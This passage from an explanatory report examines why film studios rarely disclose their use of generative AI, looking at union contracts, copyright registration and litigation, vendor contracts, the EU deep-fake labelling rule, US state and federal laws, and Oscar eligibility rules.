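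Disputes about films may be harder to see because unions usually pursue grievances privately and arbitration hearings are not normally open to the public. A dispute over an undisclosed digital replica could be settled without any news report, so the number of known cases is a poor measure of how often unions have caught producers concealing AI.

Fear of grievances also does not explain which uses studios keep quiet about. The contracts are strictest about AI that copies or replaces performers, and set few requirements for storyboards and scenery. If studios were mainly worried about breaches, they would talk freely about storyboards and avoid discussing changes to an actor's performance. But they give few details of AI planning work on named films, while Fincher explained how he had altered his actors' lips. Studios are open about generated scenery, which fits this explanation better but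 also fits several others.

The bargaining explanation is stronger. According to TheWrap, the studios have long been reluctant to accept contract terms for technology without an established record of use. In 2026 they used this argument against the Tilly Tax. They also opposed sharing revenue from AI licences, saying they had not yet worked out how to earn real income from such deals. A planned partnership between Disney and OpenAI had collapsed earlier in the year, after OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora. Both arguments would have been harder to sustain if a studio had boasted of a successful synthetic actor or a lucrative licence.

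This gives studios a reason not to publicise the uses of AI that unions want to be paid for. It could equally be a reason not to adopt those uses yet. TheWrap's studio sources presented synthetic performers as something the companies had not adopted, and if that was true, the studios had no use of them to conceal.

The timing of announcements gives little support to the theory that studios keep quiet about AI to win better terms from the guilds. SAG-AFTRA opened its talks in February 2026, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* dates the tentative deal to 2 May. Netflix bought Ben Affleck's AI company in March, during the bargaining round. Amazon announced its three AI-assisted series on 27 May, before directors had voted on their contract.

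On 16 July, Netflix said in its regular quarterly report that it had used generative AI on about 300 titles. Three weeks earlier, the DGA (2026) had announced that its members had ratified the last of the three contracts. The timing is weak evidence that Netflix held the figure back, because the figure covered the first half of the year and Netflix could hardly have published it before the end of June.

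The companies that talk most about AI are also bound by these contracts. The AMPTP's list for the directors' agreement includes Netflix and Amazon companies, as well as The Wonder Project Productions. Jon Erwin, whose company is The Wonder Project, described the AI in *Young Washington* in more detail than almost any other director has given. The agreements evidently did not stop any of them from speaking, and the published terms do not ban announcing AI use.

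The unions may have more influence over smaller companies. Netflix can afford lawyers to check whether an AI-generated cavalryman counts as a Synthetic before it mentions him to shareholders. An independent producer who is unsure may say nothing to avoid paying for legal advice. Crabtree-Ireland wants uncertainty to discourage producers from using synthetic performers, but it could also discourage them from asking the union whether they must give notice in a doubtful case.

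The guilds stay silent about what they know partly because their contracts require confidentiality. If a writers' union learned in a confidential meeting how a studio was using AI on scripts, it could not publicly correct a misleading interview by the studio's chief executive, and its members might assume it had been told nothing. The guilds accepted confidentiality in return for information that companies would probably not have shared in public, and that information lets them prepare for the next negotiation. But confidentiality also prevents the guilds from informing audiences, and few other organisations have both the knowledge and the motive to contradict a studio.

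The next test of the bargaining theory will come when the IATSE and Animation Guild contracts expire in 2027. If studios fear that disclosure would help unions in negotiations, they will probably say less about AI in storyboards, design and animation as those talks approach, and more once they have a deal.

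## How does copyright law discourage disclosure?

Copyright creates two risks for a studio that uses generative AI. The studio may not own the images a model produces, so a rival could copy them. The images may also resemble someone else's work closely enough for its owner to sue. Announcing the use of AI draws attention to both risks, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it. But a company that registers a film's copyright has to declare the AI-generated parts.

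### Who owns a generated shot?

American copyright protects only what a human created. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this by trying to register a picture with his machine as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*).

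The appeals court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to be an author, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone. On a film, someone at a vendor writes the prompts and chooses among the results. The Office addressed such cases in a January 2025 report and concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not make their writer an author. A prompt such as "an icy river at dusk" is an idea, which copyright does not protect, and the model fills in the shapes and the light. Repeated prompting does not help, because the Office compares it to re-rolling dice.

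Judges may disagree with the Office. Jason Allen says he entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Office refused to register it because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. He sued in Denver, arguing that AI-assisted art is a human creation, according to Law360's *Mealey's Copyright*. If courts accepted his argument, a studio could own the copyright in a shot that its artists had refined through hundreds of prompts.

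Under the Office's rules, a studio can still own much of a film that AI helped make. If an artist feeds in a drawing, copyright covers whatever remains visible of it in the result. It also covers changes the artist makes afterwards, and the way an editor selects and arranges generated shots. According to the Office's report, a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds qualifies for copyright as a whole, although those effects and backgrounds do not qualify separately. The blue eyes in *Dune: Part Two* raise little difficulty because artists painted the examples and the software repeated what they had done.

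### What the studio must declare

A studio gets its copyright automatically, but it must normally register an American film before it can sue for copying. Since March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial. The applicant describes what people created and, in a separate part of the form, excludes what the software generated. A brief description is enough, and an applicant who is unsure how to fill out the form can state that the work contains AI-generated material.

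The registration is a public record, so if a studio follows the rules, any reporter could look up its disclosure, though an entry excluding "some AI-generated footage" would not identify the shots. The studio need not mention storyboards or discarded script ideas, because they do not appear in the finished film.

One early case might have made lawyers fear publicity. The artist Kris Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, in 2022 without telling the Copyright Office that Midjourney had made the pictures. The Office learned this from Kashtanova's social media posts. It cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures but not the pictures themselves. If Kashtanova hadn't posted about using Midjourney, the original registration might have survived, at least until someone challenged it in court.

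### Forty generated shots in a film

Suppose a 100-minute film has 2,000 shots of three seconds each, and a vendor generated 40 of them from text prompts, showing rivers, distant crowds and a ruined city. Those shots total two minutes, which is probably too much to count as trivial, so the studio should register the film but exclude the AI-generated footage from its copyright claim.

| Part of the film | Does the studio own it? | What could a rival copy? |
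|---|---|---|
| The other 1,960 shots | Yes | Nothing |
| The 40 generated pictures | No | The pictures |
| An actor whom artists later added to one of them | Yes | Only the generated background |
| Dialogue and music over the 40 shots | Yes, or it has a licence | Nothing |
| The order and timing of all 2,000 shots | Yes | Nothing |

A rival could therefore reuse two silent minutes of scenery, but it could not sell copies of the film or re-create its editing. If a generated face looked like a real actor, that actor might have a separate claim.

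The rival would also have to know which shots to copy. A shot picked at random has a 2% chance of being one of the 40, and a wrong guess infringes the studio's copyright. Staying silent therefore protects the studio, because the rival has to guess. But this protection is worth little for a shot of a river, since the rival could generate its own almost as cheaply as it could copy the studio's.

Copyright law gives a studio a strong reason not to disclose that it generated a valuable design, such as a monster's, from a prompt. Another company might be free to put the same creature on toys, and the studio might own only what its artists added when they built and animated it. Even a studio with no wish to hide its use of AI has a reason to have an illustrator redraw the picture, because it then owns whatever the illustrator contributes, though tracing the generated image would contribute little.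 These incentives could help explain why studios say so much less about AI in concept art than in backgrounds, but no studio is known to have given them as a reason.

### When the picture resembles someone else's

The other risk is that a generated shot copies an existing work. Image generators sometimes produce close copies, particularly of characters that appear many times in their training material. A studio can infringe copyright without meaning to. For each work infringed, a court can award $750 to $30,000 without proof of financial loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A studio might worry more that the court will order it to stop showing the film.

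A copyright owner has to prove both that someone copied the work and that the result is too similar to it. An artist whose painting of a city happens to resemble another artist's has not infringed if they never saw the other painting. Using a generator weakens that defence. Midjourney (2025), answering the studios' lawsuit, told the court that its models had trained on "billions of publicly available images". Perhaps the best legal argument against disclosure is that publicly naming the generator behind a shot helps anyone with similar pictures online to argue that the shot derives from theirs.

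A vendor can hardly estimate how often accidental copying happens. The studios suing Midjourney showed the court Midjourney-generated images of their characters, but a magistrate judge let them withhold the prompts for the images they did not show. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* (2026) noted that it was unclear how many prompts Disney had needed. A vendor who asks for a villain in a dark helmet has less to fear if Disney needed hundreds of deliberate attempts to get Darth Vader than if it needed only one.

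The lawsuit closest to a studio's situation concerns what companies showed to the public, rather than how a developer trained a model. Alcon Entertainment, which produced *Blade Runner 2049*, sued Tesla and Warner Bros. Discovery over the launch of a Tesla driverless taxi on Warner's studio lot in October 2024. Alcon says it refused to let Tesla use an image from the film at the event, and that Tesla then showed an AI-generated picture resembling it.

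### What the courts have and have not decided

Most of the other suits are against AI developers. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) listed 138 suits at the end of August, including Alcon's, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported eight new ones in November. In many of them, the main question is whether training on copyrighted work without permission is "fair use", an exception to copyright. To decide, judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took, and the harm to the owner's market.

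An appeals court first ruled on the question on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had trained its search tool on short summaries of legal points, called headnotes, from the competing research service Westlaw. The judges ruled against Ross and called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reported.

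| Case | Decision on training | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Fair use for a language model, but not for keeping a library of pirated books | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Fair use on the evidence presented, though the judge thought such training usually would not be | Heading for trial on other issues |
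| Authors and newspapers v. OpenAI | None yet on fair use | Both sides arguing the point in October |
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney | None yet on fair use | Exchanging evidence |

The entries for Anthropic and Meta follow a summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026), except for the size of the settlement, which comes from Mills. The OpenAI entry comes from a brief by the Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights-holders' group, which argues that developers can already buy licences for training, so unlicensed training costs owners money.

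None of the three decisions concerns a model that makes pictures. Ross's tool found court opinions and generated nothing, and the other two cases were about books. In a case about a video generator, a judge might follow the Ross decision if the judge thought the generator competed with the film-makers whose work trained it, or might prefer the reasoning in the Anthropic case if the judge thought the generator had a new purpose. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concluded in early November that the courts had not settled the matter.

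A ruling against a developer would not automatically make the studios that used its software infringers, because a studio normally copies nothing during training. But it could disrupt a production if the developer withdrew the model partway through. Some of the developers being sued supply film-makers. Artists used Runway's software on *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and in July 2026 a photography company accused Runway and two other firms of training on at least 100,000 of its car pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

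Courts also haven't decided who is responsible when a user's prompt produces a copy. Midjourney has asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios argue that Midjourney is misreading the ruling, which they say still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. If Midjourney wins, copyright owners will have more reason to sue the people who use these copies, including film companies.

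Even the test for similarity may change. In June, a federal appeals court that covers California agreed to rehear a case in which it will probably rewrite the test, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026). A lawyer clearing a generated shot in late 2026 is therefore guessing at rules that may change before the film comes out.

### Contracts that pass the risk along

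Film companies deal with this uncertainty mostly through contracts. Before a distributor pays for a film, it checks the chain of title, the paperwork that proves the producer's rights. An AI-generated shot leaves a gap in this paperwork because it has no copyright to transfer. The producer can fill the gap only by explaining which tool made the shot, what terms applied to its use, and what people added.

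The producer gets that information from its vendors. An effects company typically warrants that its work is original or properly licensed and infringes nobody's rights. It also agrees to indemnify the producer, meaning it will cover the producer's losses if that promise proves false. The producer makes similar promises to the studio. A vendor that used a generator without telling anyone may have broken its contract even if nobody sues over the shot. Its indemnity may be worth little, because a small effects company cannot pay for a studio's delayed release.

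Insurance covers part of the remaining risk. Distributors usually insist on an errors and omissions policy, which pays for legal defence and damages if someone claims that a film copied their work or defamed them. An insurer can ask about generative AI before it agrees to cover a film, and a false answer may give it grounds to refuse a later claim. The policy does not compensate a studio that finds it cannot stop a rival from copying a monster from its film.

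Netflix's *Using Generative AI in Content Production*, published in August 2025, requires production partners to tell their contact at the company about any intended use of generative AI. For low-risk uses, that may be enough. A use is low-risk if it is temporary, imitates nobody else's work, and does not replace performers or union-covered work without consent, and if the tool does not store the production's material or train on it.

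Netflix requires written approval if AI-generated material will appear in the finished programme, or if the work involves a performer's likeness, personal data or someone else's intellectual property. It also wants to approve the use of AI to generate main characters or settings central to the story. An artist may therefore only need to mention generating a rough storyboard, but has to wait for permission to generate a ruined city for the finished film.

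The condition about storing material addresses the risk of leaks. Midjourney's terms make prompts and the resulting pictures public by default, so an artist who described an unreleased film's monster in a prompt could reveal it to strangers.

These arrangements pass information from the artist to the vendor, producer, studio and insurer, but none requires anyone to tell the audience. Netflix's reporting rule probably helped it count the 300 titles it announced in July 2026. The arrangements also give vendors a reason to underreport, because reporting a generated shot can lead to a delay, a rejection or awkward questions from a lawyer.

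### Suing AI companies while using AI

The studios are also defending their own copyrights against AI companies. In February 2026 a realistic video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a Los Angeles roof went viral. Someone had made it with Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. According to The Economist, the Motion Picture Association, which is the studios' trade body, wrote to ByteDance demanding that it stop what they called copyright infringement, as did Disney, Paramount and others. ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and added safeguards to the software.

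Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, calling its service a "bottomless pit of plagiarism". Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit in September, seeking $150,000 for each infringed work, according to The Next Web's *Midjourney turns the tables, demanding the studios suing it reveal their AI*. Disney is also suing MiniMax, a Chinese developer of video software.

Midjourney raised the studios' own use of AI in its first answer to the lawsuit, in August 2025. It told the court that "many dozens" of its subscribers had email addresses belonging to the companies suing it, and that many of the studios' effects vendors also used Midjourney. It argued that the studios "cannot have it both ways" and pleaded unclean hands, a defence that asks a judge to refuse help to a claimant who has behaved wrongly in the same matter.

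This is some of the better evidence that people at the traditional studios have used an image generator. Midjourney can check its own subscriber records, and its lawyers risk punishment if they knowingly mislead a judge. But an email address does not show what anyone made, or whether it had anything to do with a film. Some of the subscribers may have worked in marketing, and a few may have been collecting examples for the lawsuit. Midjourney was vaguer about vendors and named none in the introduction, where it made the claim.

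Midjourney then demanded records of the studios' AI use. On 15 June, the magistrate judge limited this demand to "consumer-facing" material. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), a summary by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, explains that the order is narrower than that phrase suggests. The studios must produce documents only about AI pictures and video that they approved for consumers and that feature the works in the lawsuit. This would include a generated Darth Vader in a finished series, but not a storyboard of Darth Vader or a generated street in an original drama.

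The magistrate judge reasoned that fair use depends on what Midjourney did with the studios' films, so the studios' own use of AI was mostly irrelevant. Midjourney had argued that a studio using the same technology in effect concedes that such models make something new. It had also appealed to industry custom, but courts do not usually accept common practice as a defence. To establish unclean hands, a defendant must show serious misconduct by the plaintiff that relates directly to the claim and has harmed the defendant personally. Tushnet pointed out that Midjourney is free to search its own records for prompts the studios entered.

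Midjourney asked the district judge, John Kronstadt, to widen the order, arguing that there was no basis for separating public from internal uses. It wanted business plans, training data and presentations to the studios' boards. Its lawyer, Bobby Ghajar, wrote that this evidence would be central to its defence if "Plaintiffs are doing the very thing they seek to punish". At a hearing in August Kronstadt suggested that the studios' own use of copyrighted works might be relevant to the market for licences, according to Daily Journal. Records showing that a studio had paid to train AI on other people's work would support its argument that Midjourney should have paid too, while records showing that it had trained without paying could help Midjourney argue that this was normal in the industry.

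Midjourney has to reveal far more about itself. In September the magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring it to copy all the image and video data used to train its video model and five generations of its image model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that a named person must also swear that nothing is missing. The public still does not get to see the data.

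A studio can consistently license AI software for its effects department and object when someone sells pictures of Batman without permission. The studios' lawyer has said they want to stop Midjourney from copying their characters, not shut it down. Their position becomes awkward if a vendor uses Midjourney to generate backgrounds for a film, because the studio then benefits from the training it is asking a court to rule against.

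The lawsuits against Midjourney give Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. a strong reason to keep quiet about AI, since Midjourney may quote anything their executives say in its court filings. Its answer quotes Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, calling technology "an invaluable tool for artists". This explanation fits the studios' behaviour fairly well. Netflix and Amazon, which have not joined the suits, discuss their AI use readily, while the three plaintiffs say much less. But Sony and Paramount are also quiet, and neither is suing Midjourney. Disney did publicise one arrangement during its suit, a short-lived deal of December 2025 to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for OpenAI's Sora. Midjourney could hardly use that deal to accuse Disney of hypocrisy, because OpenAI had agreed to a licence.

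### Does silence reduce the risk?

Staying silent can only make a copyright dispute less likely to begin. It doesn't change who owns a shot or whether the shot infringes. If the studio sues someone for copying the ruined city, the defendant can demand to know how the studio made it, and if someone sues the studio, the vendor's files will show which software the artist used.

It is doubtful that staying silent about AI protects a studio from infringement claims. An artist who recognises their painting in a film will complain about the likeness whether or not the studio has mentioned AI. Waiting for the three-year time limit on copyright claims to pass may not help either, because federal courts in California generally count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. A film can earn money for decades, so an artist might first see it on television ten years after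 its release and still be able to sue.

Deliberately misstating an important fact in a copyright application is a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500. Losing the registration would matter more, because the studio could not pursue its lawsuit without a valid one. A replacement would come too late for the studio to recover legal fees or the fixed awards of up to $150,000 for copying that had already begun. To defeat a registration, though, an opponent must show that the applicant knew the information was wrong and that the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The second is hard to show for a film in which people made 98% of the shots, because the Office would probably have registered it with the generated footage excluded.

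Copyright law gives studios some reason not to ask their vendors about AI. The Supreme Court held in Unicolors v. H&M (2022) that an honest mistake of fact or law does not invalidate a registration. A studio that doesn't know its vendor generated 40 shots can therefore sign the registration form in good faith and keep its registration, while a studio that asked and found out must declare them. But a studio with valuable characters to protect would usually do better to ask. The Court added that judges may treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, and ignorance is no defence to infringement, although it can keep the damages below the maximum for wilful copying.

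### Have licensed models made studios more open?

Some companies sell what they call "clean" models, trained only on material they own or have licensed. The best known in film is Marey, a video generator that the AI company Moonvalley developed with Natasha Lyonne's studio, Asteria, and released in 2025. Adobe makes a similar promise about its image generator, Firefly, and offers to protect business customers against some copyright claims. If fear of infringement suits were the main reason film-makers don't disclose their use of AI, those who used these tools would talk about them freely.

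Lyonne spoke openly about using AI trained on licensed material, and critics attacked her anyway, because a licence does not reassure an artist who fears losing work. Lionsgate also announced in 2024 that Runway would build a custom model from the studio's film library. Owning the films made the announcement safer, but TheWrap reported a year later that the project had run into trouble, partly because one studio's library was too small.

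However, licensed training data cannot be the main condition for openness about AI use. Jon Erwin, among the most open directors, used general-purpose tools such as Luma's. Netflix announced that it had used AI for the collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, and did not cite the model's training data as the reason it could disclose this. Both had other reasons to publicize their use of AI.

A "clean" label is also hard to check. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the pictures used to train Adobe's Firefly were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe's picture library, which Adobe was entitled to use for training. A discovery like this could embarrass a studio that had publicly claimed to use a clean model, so studios have a reason to say nothing about training data.

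Licensing the training data does not help a studio own what the model generates. A city generated from a text prompt has no human author, whether the developer trained the model on licensed footage or on pictures taken from the internet. The studio must exclude the city from its copyright registration, and a rival may copy it.

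## Does a studio have to tell audiences, festivals or award voters?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a studio to tell ticket-buyers that a film contains AI-generated images. The European Union has required it since August for some films, mainly those that use AI to fake or alter a performance, but the rule does not cover work finished before then. The main film and television academies have reserved the right to ask about AI, but this does not require studios to tell the public.

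### Europe's rule on deep fakes

Since 2 August 2026, under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake "shall disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". The Act defines deep fakes broadly, as AI-generated or AI-altered pictures and sound that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

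In July, the European Commission (2026) said it takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, which covers an invented actor who looks human but not a dragon. Content can count even if the film-makers did not mean to deceive anyone. But the Commission also considers what an audience expects, and it thinks AI backgrounds and special effects are unlikely to mislead people who know they are watching a film. It is stricter about AI-generated actors, digital replicas, de-ageing and simulated performances, "including parts thereof".

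The table applies this reading to some uses of AI discussed earlier, assuming that the film-makers did the work after the rule took effect.

| Use of AI | Probably a deep fake? | What the audience must be told |
|---|---|---|
| A collapsing building in a drama such as *The Eternaut* | No | Nothing |
| A generated street behind unaltered actors | No | Nothing |
| A star made to look thirty years younger | Yes | A label that does not spoil the film |
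| A generated actor in a human role | Yes | A label that does not spoil the film |
| Generated footage in a documentary that passes for a real recording | Yes | Usually a full label, from the start |
| Storyboards, or a plot twist from a chatbot | No | Nothing |

The rule will therefore mainly affect faces and voices, and will reveal little about the planning and writing that film-makers seldom discuss.

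The Act sets a lighter duty for evidently artistic or fictional works, whose makers need only disclose that there is a deep fake, and may do so in a suitable way that doesn't get in the way of watching or enjoying the work. Bechmann, De Gregorio and Botan (2026), who led the drafting of the labelling section of the EU's code of practice, suggest that a streaming service could put the letters "AI" beside the picture, and that a cinema or festival could print them on the ticket. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it has obeyed the law.

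Disclosure must come no later than the viewer's first exposure to the deep fake, which is awkward for cinemas. In *A clear lens on AI transparency of AI in film*, the law firm Bird & Bird asked whether, under an earlier draft of the code, a notice in the end credits would be enough if AI had aged an actor. The final code mentions end credits as a possible place for the notice but keeps the deadline, and the credits roll long after the audience has seen the actor's face. A cautious distributor would also put the notice on the ticket.

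The rules are stricter for documentaries. The Commission says that where a deep fake is both informative and creative, the informative side takes precedence, so the standard label applies. Under the code, that label is a visible mark at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. The generated battles in *The American Experiment* might not need a label, because no viewer could think a camera had recorded the American Revolution. Viewers could much more easily mistake a generated scene set in the 1990s for real footage.

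David Fincher's *Cliff Booth* is hard to classify. Changing an actor's lips to match a line from another take could count as simulating part of a performance, or as a minor adjustment that does not affect whether viewers find the shot authentic. The answer could also differ from shot to shot, because nobody has to label deep fakes made before 2 August, and Fincher was still planning to fix some shots in late November. A studio could likewise release a film in 2027 without a label if its vendor finished the de-ageing in June 2026. The lack of AI labels in European cinemas this winter is therefore poor evidence that studios are breaking the law.

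The Act applies to American companies when people in the EU see the results. A company that ignores the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. On a film, this may be a vendor with no control over tickets or credits, so studios and vendors will presumably have to settle in their contracts who has to comply.

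A studio could leave the label off its American copies, but it could hardly keep Americans from finding out, because any reporter who saw the label on the French version could write about it.

### California and New York

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European rule, but it regulates companies that make AI generators and does not require studios to disclose that they used one. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, a company whose system has more than a million monthly users must offer a detection tool and add information about origin to the images, video and sound the system generates. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) quotes an exclusion for "exclusively non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive experiences".

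New York requires a visible notice, but only in advertisements. Its law took effect on 9 June 2026 and was the first state law aimed at digitally created human performers in commercial advertising, according to Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026). The central duty, as quoted by the law firm MSK, is to "conspicuously disclose in such advertisement that a synthetic performer is in such advertisement". "Synthetic performer" means much the same as "Synthetic" in the SAG-AFTRA contract.

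The law exempts films and most of their publicity. A trailer needs no notice if its use of the synthetic performer "is consistent with its use in the underlying work", according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). A studio can therefore include an AI-generated waiter in a film and its trailer without disclosure, but the exemption would not cover a character created only for the trailer. The law also exempts AI that only translates a human performer's words, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026).

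A 30-second car advert with a generated driver must carry a notice, but a two-hour film with the same driver in the leading role need not. Even advertisers face only small penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*. The duty also applies only to advertisers who know about the synthetic performer, so they have little reason to question a vendor.

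Older laws against deceptive advertising still apply. A studio could break them by printing a false "no AI" claim on a poster, but it would be much harder to argue that a studio had deceived anyone by saying nothing.

### The bills in Congress

None of the federal labelling bills has become law. In April 2026 Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, introduced the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026) with one colleague from each party. It would require companies that offer generative software to put a "machine-readable" disclosure in the pictures, video and sound it produces. Large websites and apps would have to show users that information "clearly and conspicuously".

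The bill has no exemption for films, and a streaming service could count as a large platform if it had at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users. But the service would only have to pass on a disclosure that was still in the file, and editing usually removes it. This duty would not apply to cinemas, which are not online platforms. Even if Congress passed the bill, regulators would have up to two years to write the detailed rules.

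In May Foushee introduced a second bill with the same title but without the first bill's duty to disclose. It would only have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set up task forces on ways to mark and identify AI content. The House Science Committee describes it as support for research, testing and standards.

The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, which Brian Schatz introduced in the Senate, is tougher. It would require the makers of AI generators to embed a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" in the output, so footage that a film-maker generated might carry a visible label. Anyone who knowingly distributed the footage for profit without the label could owe up to $25,000 in damages. Whether the bill would affect films depends on how it defines the content it covers and on any exceptions the Federal Trade Commission made, such as for trivial amounts.

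### Oscars, Emmys and festivals

The Oscars' rules focus more on who did the work than on what studios must disclose. For films released in 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits acting eligibility to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires screenplays to be "human-authored". The Academy may also request more information about a film's use of generative AI and its human authorship.

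So a wholly generated actor cannot win an Oscar, and neither can a script written by a chatbot. Cases in between are less clear. A writer who takes one plot twist from ChatGPT has presumably still written the screenplay, but the published summary does not define when a script stops being human-authored. Adrien Brody would probably remain eligible for *The Brutalist*, since he performed the role and software only adjusted some vowels. The word "demonstrably" suggests that film-makers would have to supply proof if challenged.

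The Academy first added wording on generative AI a year earlier, in its rules for the 98th Oscars. Under those rules, using the tools did not in itself help or harm a film's chances, and voters were to consider how central a human was to the work. The Academy told NPR that its standards had always evolved with technology, including sound, colour and computer graphics (*Academy announces major overhaul to rules*, 2026).

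Binns and Thomas (2026), writing for an Australian research centre, note that the new rules do not ban AI and leave voters to judge whether people drove a film's creative direction. But voters can't judge this well unless someone tells them what the software did. The Academy may get an answer from the studio, but its announced rules include no promise to publish that answer or pass it on to members. Voters get more help in visual effects, where they must watch three-minute reels comparing shots before and after the effects work. A reel can show that a city was added to a shot, but not necessarily whether an artist or an AI model made it.

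The Television Academy, which awards the Emmys, took a similar approach in 2025. It said that its awards would still recognise human storytelling, whatever the tools, and reserved the right to ask about AI in submissions, which works best when somebody already suspects that AI was used.

Each film festival sets its own entry conditions, so a producer might have to answer a question about AI for one festival but not another. Festivals' choices now matter more to the Oscars, because the top prize at Cannes, Venice, Berlin or certain other festivals can qualify a film for the international category without its country selecting it. The Academy can still ask the winner its own questions. The deep-fake rule also applies at festivals in the EU, which is why the code of practice mentions festival tickets.

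### What film-makers tell people voluntarily

Some film-makers disclose more than any rule requires. In September 2026 the director Danny Boyle volunteered that *Ink*, his film for Netflix, had "about 30 seconds" of AI images (Murphy, 2026, *Danny Boyle Used AI for New Film 'Ink'*). The team had used AI to animate photographs. Boyle's statement was more informative than most official announcements because it gave both the amount and the purpose, and it would have fitted into one line of the credits.

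Other productions advertise that they used no AI, as *Heretic* and *Pluribus* did. Such a claim is becoming harder to prove. gen-ai.news' *You Don't Have to Use AI in Your Film* (2026) describes distributors, sales agents and broadcasters adding the question "How was this made?" to the paperwork on who owns a film, though there is no established way to answer it. A small producer who has never used an image generator may now have to keep records to show it. Those records would also support a credit, but they go to the distributor rather than the audience.

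The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, runs a certification mark for human-written work, but its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, called labelling AI content "the more effective solution" when she backed Congresswoman Valerie Foushee's April bill, according to Foushee's office. A human-made mark puts the burden of paperwork on honest artists, while people who use AI can simply leave it off. But artists have much more reason to claim a mark that attracts customers than to volunteer for one that puts them off.

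Documentary-makers have gone further than the rest of the industry. In 2024 the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of producers who find and license historical material, published guidelines on generative AI. It asked film-makers to log what they generate and with which software, and to let the audience know, for example with text on the screen or a distinctive frame around the picture. The log matters because another producer may find a generated photograph years after the film was made and take it for a real one.

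### A rating for AI

In *The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System*, Kaufman (2026) proposes an AI rating for films, like the ratings parents use to check for sex and violence. He borrows a ten-point scale from the video journalist Dave Jorgenson. A video made from a single prompt would score ten, and one whose editor corrected AI-drafted captions would score one. A non-profit called Real Good AI has designed a similar scale. Kaufman would also accept four grades from "no AI" to "fully AI".

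He raises most of the difficulties himself. Somebody would have to decide what separates a rating of two from a three, hear appeals and deal with companies that refused to take part. He also doubts that the studios would join. They adopted film ratings in 1968 partly to keep censors away, but an AI rating would make them admit to AI use that he thinks they would rather hide.

Another problem is that a single number combines uses of AI that viewers care about differently. Two minutes of generated rivers and two minutes of a generated leading actor could get the same score, although far more people in NRG's survey objected to the generated actor.

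A plain "AI was used" label would be even less helpful. Suppose that 95 of 100 films use some AI tool, including noise reduction, and that ten of them alter or generate a performance. A film picked at random has a 10% chance of being one of those ten. If all 95 carry the label, the chance for a labelled film is 10 in 95, or about 10.5%, so a viewer who wants to avoid those ten learns almost nothing from the label.

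A useful label would state what the studio used AI for, how much it used and whether this affected anyone's performance. For the film with 40 generated shots described earlier, it might read: "AI generated 40 background shots, about two minutes in all. Nobody used AI to alter the actors' faces or voices." It could leave out masking and noise reduction. In the EU's testing, people understood its icons better when the letters "AI" came with the word "generated" or "modified", so the code offers both versions and encourages companies to say what they changed.

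Such a label would still not cover AI use in the storyboards and the script. A concept artist might want a list of every discarded drawing, even if few viewers would. A production could keep that information in a separate record for guilds and crew, as it already keeps records for insurers.

### Why tell the audience?

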